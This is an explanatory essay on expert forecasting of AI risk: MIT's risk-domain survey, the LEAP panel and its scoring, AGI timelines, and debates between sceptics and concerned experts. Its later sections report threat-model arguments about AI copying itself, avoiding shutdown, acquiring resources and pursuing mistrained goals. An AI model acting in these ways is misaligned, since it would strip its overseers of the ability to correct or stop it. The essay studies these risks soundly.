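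Several panelists complained about the threshold. One calculated that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year were out of work for a year, the loss would count as catastrophic even if society as a whole were flourishing. Others treated $100 billion over five years as $20 billion a year and said cybercrime or AI-assisted scams already cost more than that. They were adding up many small losses, while other experts might have pictured one enormous disaster. Another panelist asked whether to count all the harm involving AI or only the harm that would not have happened without it.

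These readings can change the average a great deal. Suppose nine experts picture a single disaster and give it a 2% chance, while a tenth adds up ordinary losses and considers $100 billion certain. Their mean is 11.8%, above the 10% line, although nine of the ten think a catastrophe very unlikely. Nobody knows how often this happened in the study, because the experts didn't say which kind of harm they were estimating.

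The team had already raised the threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion after testing the questionnaire on six experts, because some existing losses were above $10 billion. This left a gap in the scale, since "severe" losses still ended at $10 billion. The team left one category, the welfare of AI systems, out of the charts because it fitted the scale so badly.

A stricter definition of catastrophe would probably give much lower figures. The existential risk tournament run by Karger and colleagues defined a catastrophe as more than 800 million deaths, and Saeri and colleagues report that its estimates of the probability by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. The tournament also had different participants, so the definition may not explain the whole difference.

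The definition also weakens the comparison with other industries. Neil Thompson, director of MIT FutureTech, said in the study's press release (GlobeNewswire, 2026) that nuclear power and aviation would treat risks at this level as intolerable. He would clearly be right about a 10% chance of a million deaths. But a 10% chance that scams cost the world $100 billion over five years is a different kind of risk, and the study's percentages combine the two. The result would have been far more useful to a regulator if the study had asked separately about deaths, money and political harm.

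### Why the percentages must not be added

The five business-as-usual figures in the table add up to 89.9%, which a reader might mistake for the chance that at least one of these catastrophes will happen. The chance that A or B happens is

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B),

so adding is correct only if the two can't happen together. For dangerous capabilities and weapons, the sum is 42.5%. If the two risks were independent, the chance of at least one would be 38%. If every weapons catastrophe were also a dangerous-capabilities catastrophe, it would be only 21.5%.

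The categories overlap. Saeri and colleagues point out that a biological weapon designed with AI's help plausibly belongs under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. Risks in one category can also cause risks in another. In Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, team member Peter Slattery calls competitive dynamics "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". If a company rushed out an unsafe system that then crippled several countries' power grids, experts could count the disaster under competitive dynamics, governance failure and dangerous capabilities.

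Panelists handled overlap between risks differently. One put the chance of catastrophe from governance failure at 40% because it causes other harms, while another gave lack of transparency a very low score because its effects belong in other categories. The team never asked for the chance of at least one catastrophe, and assuming the risks are independent doesn't give a reliable estimate. Eighteen independent risks of exactly 10% would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe, but no expert in the study was asked to consider that figure.

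### Many high risks, no shared priority

Every expert also chose up to three of the 24 categories that most concerned them over the next five years. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of experts, followed by power centralization (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared reality (21.6% each). If everyone had picked three categories at random, about 12.5% would have chosen each one, so experts chose the top category only about twice as often as expected by chance.

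This is compatible with high averages for most categories, because each expert could choose only three top concerns. The whole panel made those choices, while specialists rated severity, which also helps explain why the two results differ. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth as a concern but twentieth in severity.

Which risk came first also depends on how the team divided the risks. Disinformation and the loss of a shared reality are closely related, and a combined category would have received between 22.1% and 43.7%, depending on how many experts chose both. As in O'Donovan and colleagues' survey of worries, merging categories could have changed the top result. A government could cite the panel to support doing more about AI risks in general, but the panel offers little guidance on which risk to tackle first.

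### How the press reported it

The headline of International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) included "One In Five Think It Could Develop Dangerous Capabilities". It presents an average probability of 21.5% as a share of experts, but an average doesn't show how many experts held a view. The experts were also estimating the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities, not the chance that AI would develop them.

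NDTV Profit gave the percentages for the five leading risks without explaining that these figures assume no new safety measures. It also described the harm as mass casualties or losses above $100 billion, leaving out the political and social harms. IDM opened with a "very real risk" of international catastrophe but later reported that the experts' top concerns varied. Qazinform's *What catastrophes could AI cause by 2030?* kept all three parts of the definition and both scenarios, which shows that a short report could be accurate.

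The researchers' own publicity encouraged some of the confusion. A heading on the project's public page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, states that 18 risk domains "carry" at least a 10% probability of catastrophe, as if the probability had been measured. The sentence below the heading attributes the figure to experts' judgment, and the working paper says the percentages summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies.

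## Forecasting panels whose predictions can be checked

A Delphi panel usually disbands after its last round, without anyone checking years later whose judgments held up. The Forecasting Research Institute set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 to do that checking. The institute sends the same people five or six questions about once a month for at least three years. Many of the questions have answers that anyone will be able to look up by a stated date, and the institute then scores each person's forecasts.

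Surveying the same people repeatedly also shows whether they have changed their minds. AI Impacts recruits respondents afresh for each survey, so its median can move because opinions changed or because different people replied. In the first LEAP survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked members how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a scale that put credit cards at 7, electricity at 8 and the rise of humans at 10. It repeated the question nine months later, in spring 2026. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts who answered both times, and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. The public's average barely moved. The shift was small, and about three quarters of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer.

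### Who is on the panel

The institute looked for experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) lists 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters, most of whom qualified by finishing in the top 2% of a US government forecasting tournament, and about 1,400 members of the public.

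Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys, superforecasters $1,000, and members of the public $8 per survey. Extra prizes reward accurate forecasts and well-argued written reasons. In the first three surveys, the median expert spent 44 minutes per survey and the median superforecaster spent 90.

The institute publishes an analysis of the forecasters' written reasons for each wave of questions. These reasons can reveal disagreements that don't show up in the forecasts themselves. In late 2025, for example, experts and superforecasters gave similar forecasts for the growth of AI companies and data centers. Some explained the boom as a bubble, while others thought that AI agents would let companies earn far more without hiring.

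The panel has its own selection problems. Of the 4,013 experts on the institute's lists, only 280 (7%) completed a survey. Other panelists joined by other routes, such as recommendations from people already invited. People with ties to effective altruism made up 28% of the experts who answered the first survey, compared with 14% of the original list. Employees of the leading AI companies made up only 8%, compared with 18% of the list. Murphy and colleagues correct for this by giving some people's answers more weight than others', and report that the main results hardly change. But weighting can only correct for traits that the institute recorded. If the company employees who joined think differently from the colleagues who declined, counting each of them about twice doesn't correct for that difference.

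Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. Experts and the public differed more. The median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of American work hours by 2030, compared with 10% for the median member of the public. In 2017, Walsh found that the public expected more of AI than experts did, but that public sample included only readers of one website. LEAP weights its public sample to match the US population, so its result is probably the better guide to public expectations.

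The experts also disagree a great deal among themselves. On questions that ask for a range, Murphy and colleagues split the total variation in forecasts into two parts:

total variance = average variance within each expert's forecast + variance between experts' central forecasts.

Each part accounts for about half, so half of the variation would remain even if every expert adopted the same central forecast.

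### How the institute scores a forecast

For yes-or-no questions, the institute uses the *Brier score*, the squared gap between the forecast probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

B = (p − o)².

Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time.

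Squaring the gap rewards honesty. If the forecaster believes 70% and says so, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she exaggerates to 90%, her expected score worsens to 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. Saying 50% also gives 0.25. But Murphy and colleagues mention that large prizes for the very best forecasters can tempt people to gamble on extreme answers.

When the answer is a quantity, panelists usually give a low, a middle and a high value, with a 25% chance each that the true answer is below the low value or above the high one. The scoring rule penalises the low value three times as heavily for being above the true answer as for being below it by the same amount, and does the reverse for the high value. This rule also makes it best for panelists to report what they believe.

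A forecaster's score means little on its own because it depends on how hard the questions are. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions are about whether the sun will rise. The useful comparison is between forecasters who answered the same questions.

Scoring also requires the institute to state in advance what will count as the answer, and these rules can produce results that look odd. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after that survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, but this didn't count because Anthropic had already released them. The institute also threw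 out an ambiguous question about AI in school lessons, which panelists had read in opposite ways.

### AGI by 2050, if it comes this century

In Wave 8, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, the institute asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile (as measured in 2025) on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
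- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

The median expert gave an 80% probability. The institute then asked panelists when the majority would agree, assuming it did so before 2100. The experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The 2050 date gives even odds of AGI only if the panel agrees on AGI this century, and there is a 20% chance that it won't. A reader who sees only the date will probably miss this condition. The overall chance by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. For it to reach 50%, the conditional chance has to reach 62.5%, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. Since 62.5% is halfway between 50% and 75%, the midpoint of the experts' dates for those two chances gives an estimate of about 2057. This estimate is rough because it combines the medians of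 separate answers, but it is the one to compare with ordinary 50% dates.

The published researchers in AI Impacts' 2024 survey expected high-level machine intelligence by 2042. That milestone includes physical work, which LEAP's definition leaves out, so this difference should make LEAP's date earlier. Other parts of LEAP's definition should make its date later. The system must beat the best tenth of professionals rather than ordinary workers, it must be on sale, and most of the panel must recognise it. The two groups of respondents also differ, and no survey has asked both about the same definition.

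### Letting the panel settle the question

The institute asks its panelists to predict what they themselves will say about AGI at a later date. When that date comes, it will poll them and use the result as the answer. If it asked only "When will AGI exist?", it could never tell who had been right, because no official body will announce that AGI has arrived, and people may still disagree about it when systems on the market pass every proposed test.

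This makes a vague question scorable. It also lets stubborn panelists make useful forecasts. Ezra Karger, who leads the research, gives the example of someone who will say that progress was rapid whatever happens, but who can still predict what everyone else will say.

The drawback is that each answer now combines a belief about AI with a belief about the panel. A panelist might expect AGI by 2045 but think economists will refuse to admit it until 2055. Panelists might also be tempted to vote for whatever makes their earlier forecasts look good. The institute plans to reward truthful voting, for example by scoring panelists' answers against their peers', but was still testing ways to do this when Murphy and colleagues wrote.

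In November 2025 these complications led to a dispute over one of LEAP's most quoted numbers. The institute had described three scenarios for 2030, including a "slow" one in which AI is a capable assistant and a "rapid" one in which it matches or surpasses the best humans in most fields. The institute reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress, but it had asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose "rapid" as the best match at the end of 2030.

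Yarrow Bouchard, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed the mismatch, and titotal explained it most fully in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. A share of votes is different from a probability. For example, a pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will be elected.

Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 20% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% if it doesn't, so the average share she expects is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%. The institute's rule for such questions penalises the square of the error, which makes 26% her best answer. If the rule penalised the size of the error instead, her best answer would be 10%, the share she expects in the more likely case. Both answers differ from the 20% chance she gives rapid progress.

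Few panelists probably worked this out in the middle of a long survey. The scenario descriptions filled more than three pages, and one superforecaster admitted he had answered the wrong question. The answers behind the 23% probably include both plain probabilities and vote shares, and nobody can separate them.

The institute corrected its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". Karger maintained that the mistake has little effect on the report's five main findings, each of which rests on several pieces of evidence. titotal accepts this but wants the institute to ask directly for the probability of rapid progress and to add separate questions that it can score. That design seems better. The direct answer can't earn a prize, but it is the answer most readers want, and it would show how far panelists' expectations for AI differ from their expectations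 for the vote.

Bouchard also objected that the "slow" scenario isn't slow. It includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by the end of 2030. A panelist who expected less progress could still choose "slow" as the closest match, but such a high minimum may have raised people's idea of normal progress.

In the Wave 8 question about AGI, the institute asked for the probability that a majority will agree. The 80% is therefore the probability of a vote's outcome, not a vote share.

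### The chance of a catastrophe

Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, the institute asked panelists how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population, or over 800 million people, within five years. They gave unconditional answers as well as answers that assumed slow or rapid AI progress up to 2030. The unconditional medians come from Insider.gr, a Greek news site that summarised a Bloomberg article on the survey.

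| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Superforecasters | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |
| Experts, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The experts' estimates for 2050 and 2100 are five times as high if progress is rapid. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before one killed so many people. The panelists also expect rapid progress to save lives. Their median forecast for deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 is 500,000 if progress is rapid and 1.65 million if it is slow, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

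The experts' 5% by 2100 equals the median in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, but the events differ. Only AI Impacts' survey would count a permanent loss of human power without mass death, and only LEAP's would count a disaster that killed a billion people but that humanity recovered from.

The severity of the event in question affects the forecasts even more than the choice of panel. When the institute asked how likely AI was to cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050, the median expert gave 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Superforecasters thus rated this smaller disaster as more likely than experts did, although they had rated the enormous one as less likely.

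### Where forecasters have been too slow

The clearest miss so far was on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems. In a survey that closed on December 20, 2025, the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

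The miss is less dramatic than it sounds. A reader commented that the set had only 15 problems, so a score of 33% means five solved, and each further problem adds almost seven percentage points. The four best earlier models had solved one problem each, and three different problems between them. GPT-5.2 still reached within weeks a level the panel had expected to take five years, but one small test can't show how wrong the panel is about AI in general.

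Both experts and superforecasters in the institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also underestimated progress on three other AI benchmarks, two of which test mathematics and general knowledge. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which covers 38 questions settled by mid-2025, found the two groups equally accurate overall.

In spring 2026 the institute asked experts, superforecasters and members of the public to predict the record 80% time horizon at the end of the year, as measured by METR, an independent research group. An 80% time horizon of two hours means that an AI system succeeds 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert two hours. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

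On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview. This was already higher than the public's forecast for December. The experts' forecast was only 18 minutes above the result, so it could still be right if progress nearly stops for the almost eight months left in the year.

The panelists also predicted when the horizon would reach eight hours. The experts' median was 2030, the superforecasters' 2028 and the public's 2037. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes about 1.2 doublings, so the experts' two answers imply that the horizon will double only about once every three years after 2026. Yet it had just doubled with a single new model. The experts may have good reasons to expect a slowdown, or many may have answered before METR's update and stayed close to the 1.5 hours given in the question.

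Nearly all these misses concern benchmarks, on which AI companies compete for the top score. The panel could still be too optimistic about how fast people will adopt AI. In 2025 the median expert expected driverless cars to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips in 2030, but nobody can check that forecast yet.

### Does accuracy now help with 2050?

The institute hopes to find out who forecasts best in the short run and then look at what those people expect in the long run. The plan is sensible but needs many more settled questions, because with hundreds of experts and only a few results, some people will rank highest by luck. The results also aren't independent. If AI companies make an unexpected breakthrough, forecasters who expected fast progress may do well on ten benchmarks at once, which is closer to one correct guess than to ten.

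Short-run scores are almost useless for testing estimates of catastrophe. If no catastrophe happens by 2030, a forecaster who gave catastrophe a 0.1% chance will have a Brier score of 0.000001, and one who gave it a 5% chance will have 0.0025. Both are nearly perfect, and the small difference doesn't show whose estimate was reasonable.

Forecasters can also predict benchmark scores well while being wrong about what the scores mean. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, people who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than people with later dates. But someone can expect scores to rise quickly and still expect AGI to take decades, because they think high scores are weak evidence of ability to do real work. Epoch AI describes this as a crucial difference between two well-known forecasters, Eli Lifland, who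 expects AGI fairly soon, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that it is several decades away. Even if both predicted next year's scores perfectly, they could still disagree about when AGI will arrive.

Murphy and colleagues have tested the link between accuracy and expectations only among the public. People who were less accurate in earlier studies tended to expect faster progress in areas such as drug discovery and driverless cars, while more accurate people tended to expect more investment in AI, but all the correlations were weak.

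Experts and superforecasters have repeatedly underestimated how quickly AI systems would improve on tests, so LEAP's date for AGI is more likely to be too late than too early. The record so far justifies moving that date modestly earlier, but the number of years is a guess, because no one has measured how errors about benchmarks carry over to a milestone that also depends on cost, reliability and a vote.

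### Metaculus and the AI Futures Project

Metaculus is a public forecasting website whose Community Prediction pools the forecasts of everyone who chooses to take part. According to Bouchard, the site attracts many people from online communities where belief in early AGI is strong. Its questions, like LEAP's, have written rules for deciding the answer, and the rules differ from one milestone to the next. In late 2025, for example, its users predicted that a reliable general household robot would arrive in mid-2032. LEAP's definition of AGI doesn't require a robot, so the date for one milestone can't be used as the date for the other.

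The nonprofit AI Futures Project lists *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress, as its first major release. Epoch AI reports that Lifland, one of the scenario's co-authors, at one point had a median date for AGI of around 2031. LEAP's experts said 2050, but that date is conditional. Without the condition, their 50% date is about 2057, which widens the gap to about a quarter of a century. The definition of AGI may account for some of the gap, since a system could exist in a laboratory years before it was affordable, on sale and accepted by most of a panel. That delay alone seems unlikely to last a quarter of a century.

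Method accounts for more of the difference. The AI Futures Project bases its timelines on a model, whereas LEAP reports the median of many personal judgments, each with its own unstated assumptions. A simple model could extend METR's time horizon from 3.1 hours in May 2026 until it reached a length the modeller considers enough for AGI. The table illustrates this with two such lengths and three growth rates. The AI Futures Project's own model is more elaborate.

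| Task length taken as AGI | Doubling every 6 months | Doubling every year | Doubling every 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 2029 | 2032 | 2043 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 2031 | 2035 | 2054 |

The LEAP experts' answers about time horizons imply roughly the slowest rate, which gives a date close to their date for AGI if the longer task is used. They probably didn't calculate their AGI date this way, but their answers are at least consistent with one another. Someone who expects the horizon to double every six months would need a separate reason to put AGI in the 2050s, such as Erdil's doubt that success on tests means success at work.

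A model makes its assumptions easy to inspect, but it is no more reliable than those assumptions. METR can measure how fast the time horizon grows, and an 80% horizon of eight hours by the end of 2027 would be strong evidence against the slowest column. No measurement yet shows which task length, if any, amounts to AGI.

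## Attempts to bring disagreeing experts together

Superforecasters and AI safety specialists give very different estimates of the risk from AI. Panels such as LEAP record the difference but do not ask the two sides to debate it. The Forecasting Research Institute has organised such debates twice, in a large tournament in 2022 and a smaller project in 2023. People with opposing views exchanged reasons for weeks or months, and their estimates hardly changed.

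### The persuasion tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, 89 of them superforecasters and 80 experts. The experts included AI researchers, people trained in synthetic biology, and think-tank researchers who study threats to human survival in general. The tournament had four stages:

1. Everyone made forecasts alone.
2. Experts joined teams of experts, and superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters.
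3. The organisers merged these into mixed teams.
4. Each team read another team's forecasts and reasons, and its members could revise their own forecasts one last time.

Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to award a prize, so for such questions the organisers rewarded participants for correctly predicting each other's estimates and for making persuasive arguments. This gave participants a reason to learn how the other side thought and to try to change its mind.

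Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), give the median estimates for AI.

| Event caused by AI by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe (more than 10% of people die) | 12% | 2.13% |
| Human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

The AI experts' estimate of the chance of extinction from AI is about eight times the superforecasters'. Experts also gave higher estimates for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, but the gap was widest for AI. The exact ratio may depend on the answer format, as the institute's "1 in X" experiment suggests, but both groups used the same format. Months of discussion did little to close the gap.

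Critics blamed the participants and the format. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about human extinction from AI before, and that some of the "AI experts" might work on robot arms. Peter McCluskey, who took part, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. Another participant, Damien Laird, said that team discussion declined over the months.

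The institute later found the two groups equally accurate overall, which didn't favor either side. This was a crude test, because each group contained both worried and unworried people. Correlating each person's accuracy with their own estimate of the chance of extinction would be more precise.

Superforecasters predicted that an AI would first win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts predicted 2030. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to the benchmark results that AI systems later achieved. The experts' Olympiad forecast was closer, but that is weak evidence that their forecasts of extinction risk are also more accurate.

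### Two months of organised argument

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people and more time. It used an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents must describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds.

Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of AI-caused extinction below 1% in the tournament. They also recruited 11 "concerned" participants, mostly AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the field well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and others in the effective altruism movement had recommended the concerned participants. The sceptics read essays on why this century might be decisive, and most questioned specialists from organisations including Google DeepMind. Every two weeks each participant had a one-to-one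 video call with someone from the other side, usually with a moderator, and had to summarise that person's view. The median sceptic worked 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

All of them estimated the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. Unlike the AI Impacts question, this definition didn't count a permanent loss of power to AI if the world remained populous and rich.

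| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Even this small change was partly due to events outside the project. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six said they lowered theirs because governments and the public were increasingly responding to AI risk.

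When the organisers asked for the best arguments on each side, the two groups produced similar lists, so they evidently knew each other's views. Rosenberg and colleagues call this "moderate evidence" against the idea that misunderstanding caused the dispute, but "strong evidence" in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems right. The organisers had picked 22 people because they already disagreed, and people with settled views may be the hardest to move. The project gives little evidence of how an undecided researcher would respond to the same 80 hours.

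In other fields, too, adversarial collaborations rarely end with one side conceding. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in them, found that about 34% reported some change of belief, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated. Many of those scholars could run an experiment together, while the participants in the AI project had only arguments and forecasts.

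### The case for a low estimate

The sceptics' case starts from the number of things that must go wrong for AI to cause human extinction before 2100. Someone must build an AI far more capable than people, it must acquire a goal that human extinction would serve, people must fail to notice or stop it, and it must then kill everyone, including those in remote places. If there were five such steps, each with a 50% chance given the earlier ones, the chance of all five happening would be about 3%. Several sceptics thought some steps were much less likely than 50%.

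They also doubted that intelligence naturally leads to dangerous goals. An AI could be helpful, indifferent or hostile, and an indifferent one might have no reason to hunt down every human. Developers train AI on human writing and correct its behaviour, which should push it towards human values. Deception and violence also have risks and drawbacks for an AI. The opposing arguments were mostly theoretical, and the sceptics thought long theoretical arguments about new technology have a poor record. They expected early accidents to provoke a strong response long before an AI could threaten everyone.

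Few of the sceptics were complacent. One said that sceptics consider a 1% risk high, and another thought that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policies as a 25% chance.

The very low numbers are the weakest part of the case. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that "powerful AI", meaning AI that outperforms people at the mental work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, would exist by 2100. If a catastrophe requires such AI, an overall risk of 0.12% implies a risk of about 1 in 750 once it exists. That is a very confident estimate about something nobody has seen, even allowing for the chance that it arrives late in the century.

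### The case for a high estimate

The concerned participants began with the fact that companies are trying to build AI capable of defeating humanity, are making progress, and don't know how to control its goals. On this view, survival requires a long chain of successes. Developers must find a method of control, every leading company must use it despite pressure to move fast, and it must keep working as AI systems grow more capable. If survival took five successes and each had an 80% chance, humanity's chance of surviving would be about 33%.

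Much of their case rests on *instrumental convergence*, the idea that very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones. An AI that wants to prove theorems and an AI that wants to make money both do better if they have more resources and nobody switches them off. Even without hating people, such an AI might remove them as a possible threat, or destroy what they need to live while using the Earth's resources for something else. Training may not prevent this, because an AI that behaves well in training can have learned a goal that matches the intended one there and differs only in new situations. It also wouldn't be enough for most developers to be careful, since limited, safe systems might be unable to stop a single unlimited one.

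The experts who were more concerned about AI risk also appealed to history in answering the sceptics. They argued that humans are the most recent example of a far more intelligent species arriving, and that large mammals on most continents died out afterwards.

This case shows convincingly that an AI with badly chosen goals could be dangerous. It is weakest in arguing that such danger is likely, because the estimate of 20% depends heavily on how often training produces such goals, which nobody in 2023 could show.

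### How a crux gets its score

A *crux* is a question whose answer would substantially change a person's view on the larger dispute. Rosenberg and colleagues wanted cruxes that would have an answer by 2030. The organisers and participants came up with about 250 ideas and selected 33 for ten-minute forecasts. Four questions received about an hour's work per person.

A good crux must have an uncertain answer, and the answer must matter. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary participant, Alice, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. She gives a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid being shut down. If that happens, her estimate of catastrophe will rise to 28%. Her estimate if it doesn't happen follows from the other three numbers, because the two possible estimates, weighted by their chances, must average out to her present one:

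0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × p₀ = 20%, so p₀ = 15.7%.

| By 2030 | Chance | Alice's new estimate | Size of change | Chance × change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI copies itself and avoids shutdown | 35% | 28% | 8.0 points | 2.8 points |
| It doesn't | 65% | 15.7% | 4.3 points | 2.8 points |

Alice should therefore expect the answer to move her estimate by 5.6 percentage points, though she can't know in which direction. An event that would be very alarming can still be a poor crux if almost nobody expects it. If Alice had given only a 1% chance of AI copying itself, with the same 28% estimate if it did, the expected change would have been under 0.2 points.

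The project's actual score uses logarithms, because a move from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. It measures how uncertain a person is with

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p),

which is largest at 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. The crux's *value of information* is the amount by which learning the answer should reduce H on average. Alice's crux would remove about 2% of her uncertainty, which puts it close to the best questions for the concerned group.

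### What the cruxes explained

The best question for narrowing the dispute was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside the laboratory. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and the median concerned participant 25%. Some version of this question would narrow the gap most for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant.

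Rosenberg and colleagues show the effect on a typical pair, under the assumed names Blake (a sceptic) and Yael.

| Chance of AI catastrophe by 2100 | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If METR finds the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Combining their forecasts gives a 22.2% chance that METR will find the abilities. The expected gap is therefore 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points. Rosenberg and colleagues report 21.48, a reduction of 5.35%. Their figure probably differs because they measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale. By either calculation, the best crux is expected to narrow a gap of almost 23 points by about one point.

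The gap between Blake and Yael would shrink only if METR didn't find the abilities, because Yael would then worry less. If METR did find them, the gap would grow.

Some popular topics were not cruxes. The median participant on each side would not change their estimate if the American economy grew by at least 4% a year until 2030, if AI became a partisan issue, or if the government required companies to test AI systems before release.

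New facts could still move the sceptics a long way, even though they expect little change. The median sceptic would go from 0.1% to 1% if METR found the abilities. But a low estimate limits how much change a sceptic can consistently expect. If a sceptic at 0.1% thought there was more than a 10% chance that she would later say 1%, her estimate today would have to be above 0.1%. The organisers also asked about only one crux at a time, so nobody knows what several surprises together would do.

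The answers may not be reliable either. In one question, participants supposed that AI had killed people in two incidents, the later one deadlier. In ten-minute forecasts, the median concerned participant said this would raise the chance of catastrophe to 37%. When they spent about an hour on a version of the same question, the median was 17%, below the group's starting estimate. Concerned participants also expected new policies to change their estimates very little, but several lowered them during the project because governments had begun to pay attention.

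### Closer over a thousand years

Both sides expected powerful AI this century, with median probabilities of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. They disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding the future. The median answer was 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among the sceptics, and three of the 11 sceptics said never. Sceptics expected some important tasks to keep needing people and robots to lag behind software. They also gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be widely used, compared with 4% among the concerned.

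The organisers then asked about a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population and a fall in average life satisfaction to below 4 out of 10.

| When AI causes one of these outcomes | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

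The figures are medians of separate answers, so the columns don't add up to exactly 100%. In the last row, the concerned group put the chance of a bad outcome within a thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. The main point of 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) is that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe over that period.

The agreement is weaker than it looks, because it depends on adding up very different outcomes and on forecasts centuries ahead, which nobody has shown any skill at making. The sceptics' 7.6% estimate for serious harm before 2100 is more useful. It is about 60 times their estimate for existential catastrophe, so people who nearly rule out extinction can still see a substantial chance of serious harm within a lifetime.

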